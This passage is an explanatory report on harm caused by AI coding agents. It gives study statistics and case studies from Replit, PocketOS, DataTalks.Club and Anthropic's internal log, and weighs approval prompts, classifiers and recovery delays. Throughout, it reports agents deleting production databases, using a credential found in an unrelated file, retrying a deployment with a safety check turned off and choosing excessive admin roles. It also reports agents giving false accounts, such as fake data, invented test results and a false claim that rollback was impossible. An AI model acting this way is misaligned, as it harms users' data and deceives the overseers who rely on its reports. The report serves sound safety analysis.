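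Agents overwrote or altered files in 44 percent of these cases, deleted files in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. Some of the worst accidents began with a small mistake. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which is also shorthand for the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. A user told another agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

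In 42 percent of cases, the harm reached outside the project, where the project's version control cannot undo it. It affected system files in 15 percent of all cases, the user's other files in 14 percent, and passwords, keys or other secrets in 13 percent.

| Recovery | Share of cases with a known outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31% | Restoring a file from Git |
| Possible with substantial effort | 29% | Restoring data from backups |
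| Partial loss | 17% | Losing work not yet committed to Git |
| Total loss | 23% | Losing personal files that had no backup |

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of cases and later in 10 percent. Deleted code can go unnoticed for a while, especially if an error message disappears too. In the other 8 percent of cases, the affected user never found out. Security researchers reported these cases, which typically involved silent theft of credentials.

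Users often lost data permanently even when they noticed the damage immediately. Forty percent of cases ended in partial or total loss, but users discovered the harm late or never in only about 18 percent. If both figures covered the same cases, users would have noticed at least 22 of every 40 permanent losses right away. The figures cover somewhat different cases, because each excludes those where the relevant information was unknown, but many of these users clearly lacked a good copy of their data, and reviewing the agent's actions more closely afterwards would not have given them one.

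In 68 percent of cases where the agent's reaction to the damage is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21 percent it acknowledged the damage and apologized, and in 11 percent it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps.

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes across all 290 reports. User approval was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. A few reports had both problems. In 56 reports, one cause was that the agent didn't follow instructions. In 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's context when it condensed a long session.

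### Why the reports don't give an accident rate

The 158 confirmed incidents come from products with millions of users. If users publicly report one accident in 100, there were about 16,000 accidents. If they report one in 10,000, there were about 1.6 million. The study has no data on the actual reporting rate or on how many sessions ended without an accident.

Users are also more likely to report losing a week's work than losing a file they restored in ten seconds, so the 40 percent figure for permanent loss is probably too high for accidents in general. In the session logs that Tang and colleagues searched, more than 90 percent of the episodes that developers complained about resulted only in wasted effort or lost trust, though those episodes also included ordinary coding mistakes. The 10 percent figure for late discovery is probably too low, since users can't report damage they haven't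 noticed yet.

For the same reason, the study can't compare the safety of different supervision styles. Automatic approval contributed to 28 percent of the reports, which is close to the 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode in June 2026. This similarity doesn't show that bypass mode adds no risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, users who file bug reports may not mention their permission settings, and 83 of the reports describe weaknesses that had not demonstrably harmed anyone. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, more than any other product, but it may have had more users or a busier public bug tracker.

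Individual cases can show more about the part that supervision played. The study covers only files, while several of the best-documented accidents involved databases.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He worked without a developer, describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the code. On 17 July, the eighth day, he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent confirmed the deletion when he asked about it, Tom's Hardware reported.

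Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, because Replit offered no way to enforce one. Lemkin had in effect asked to approve every change, but the harness never held changes for his approval, so in practice he ended up reviewing them afterwards.

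The agent also made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin eventually recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known better, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

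SaaStr describes the recovery as successful, so the harm was mainly the interruption and the time spent getting the data back. It could have been much worse, since Lemkin came close to accepting that the data was gone. After an accident, a developer should check the provider's documentation or ask its support staff about recovery options, rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

An enforced approval prompt would probably have saved the database if it had included a plain warning that the command would erase live records, because Lemkin had just ordered a freeze and was unlikely to agree to that. A prompt that showed only the command might not have helped, because he was leaving the technical details to the agent.

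A separate development database would have helped more. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not expected. With separate databases and no access to the live one, the agent could have deleted only test data, however Lemkin supervised it. Within days, Replit announced this separation, better rollback, and a planning-only mode. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze.

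According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan now have seven days of history for the live database. If they discover bad data more than seven days after the error, they can no longer use that history to restore the database to an earlier point, and the damage may be permanent.

### PocketOS and a token with too much access

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and other rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in April 2026:

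1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential.
2. It looked for another way in and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to manage web domains.
3. It used the token to tell Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume.
4. The volume held the production database. Railway's system deleted it immediately, without asking for confirmation, and the backups stored with it disappeared too.

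The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

In the meantime, Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, people were arriving to collect vehicles from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He expected the payment records alone to take weeks to sort out, because newer customers were still being billed but had no accounts in the restored database.

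Railway eventually recovered everything. In its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway explains that it keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. It also confirmed the recovery to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to do so, and that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete production data. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both sides had reasons to blame someone else, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure. They agree that a token created for a minor job gave the agent far more access than it needed.

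Crane doesn't say which mode Cursor was in or mention a permission prompt. By his account, the agent acted entirely on its own, so the deletion could only be corrected afterwards. The project's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its action, but the exchange shows that the rules were available to the model and didn't stop it.

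Requiring approval for every action would have given Crane a good chance to stop this one. The request contained the word `volumeDelete`, which had no obvious place in a routine task. But the volume appeared only as a long ID, so the prompt wouldn't have shown that it held production data. A user who also assumed the agent was working on staging might have approved the request.

Selective checking could have caught the problem a step earlier. Anthropic's list of actions its classifier should block includes almost the same behavior, an agent searching for other credentials after a login error. Cursor's *Run Modes* now also describes a classifier, which can read the script a command runs before deciding whether to allow the command. If the classifier blocks an action that the agent still considers justified, Cursor prompts the user. Cursor warns that the classifier can allow calls the user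 would have blocked.

Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through its API took effect at once. Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delaying the deletion of backups. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so the delay alone would have let him undo it almost immediately.

The case for an approval prompt is much weaker when a deletion is easy to undo. Suppose the deletion caused ten rental companies to lose five hours of work each. A 10-second prompt that the user always answered correctly would save time if more than one call in 18,000 did this much harm. If the owner could undo the deletion in ten minutes, the same prompt would save time only if more than one call in 60 were harmful. This calculation leaves out damage that nobody notices within 48 hours, which delaying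 the deletion would not prevent.

The case also suggests another reason to treat the 40 percent figure for permanent loss with caution. Users tend to write about an accident while it is still unfolding, so some losses that looked permanent in the 290 reports may have been recoverable. Anyone who classified this accident from Crane's original post would have recorded three months of missing data, and Lemkin also believed at first that his database was gone.

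A similar accident at DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs courses, came to light in March 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was building a new website on the same infrastructure as the live course platform, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. His Claude Code agent created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the platform's production database. Amazon's cloud service, which hosted the data, restored it within about a day.

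A check before the clean-up would have been the best chance to prevent this. Grigorev was managing the infrastructure with Terraform, which can list everything it is about to destroy. A reviewer would still have had to notice the database in that list, but that is easier than predicting what a clean-up command will do. Separate infrastructure for the new website would have protected the course platform even if nobody had read the list.

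### Anthropic's logged accidents and near misses

Companies that develop agents also record accidents that happen when their own staff use them. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents that misbehaved and has published three examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared Git server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database.

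Anthropic attributes all three to overreach rather than honest mistakes such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. The PocketOS accident apparently involved both, because the agent used a credential nobody had given it and then misjudged what the deletion would affect.

Anthropic doesn't say how the employees were supervising these agents, how they discovered the problems or what they recovered, so we can't tell from the log which style of supervision failed. The token stayed inside the company, but a faulty migration could have corrupted live data that users keep changing.

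Anthropic also published examples adapted from the log to show what auto mode should block. In one, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent tried again with the check turned off. In another, an agent prepared to post a script on a public website to share it for debugging. An engineer who approved each action could have refused both. Reviewing afterwards might be enough for the deployment if the new version was sound or easy to withdraw, but it would come too late for a confidential script, because somebody might already have copied it.

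By August 2026 auto mode was the default for Claude Code inside the company, and Anthropic described three actions that its classifier had stopped there:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
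- When a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In each case the agent then found a safer way to continue or consulted the user. These examples show that a classifier can stop serious harm in real work, though an engineer in manual mode might have refused the same commands. A person might most easily have missed the mass shutdown, because it came late in a long session, when approval fatigue is likely to be worst.

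Anthropic chose the examples itself and doesn't publish how many harmful actions the classifier allowed in the same period. In Anthropic's earlier test on real overreach, the classifier missed 17 percent of cases. At that rate, about one harmful action would get through for every five the classifier blocked. The rate may be lower now that Anthropic has strengthened the classifier, but readers can't tell from a list of successes.

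The three near misses would also have differed in how much a later reviewer could undo. An administrator could have withdrawn the excessive role in a minute, which would have been enough if nobody had misused it. Restarting the training jobs, which ran on hundreds of GPUs, would have erased any progress since they last saved. If the report had gone public, nobody could have fully reversed the leak.
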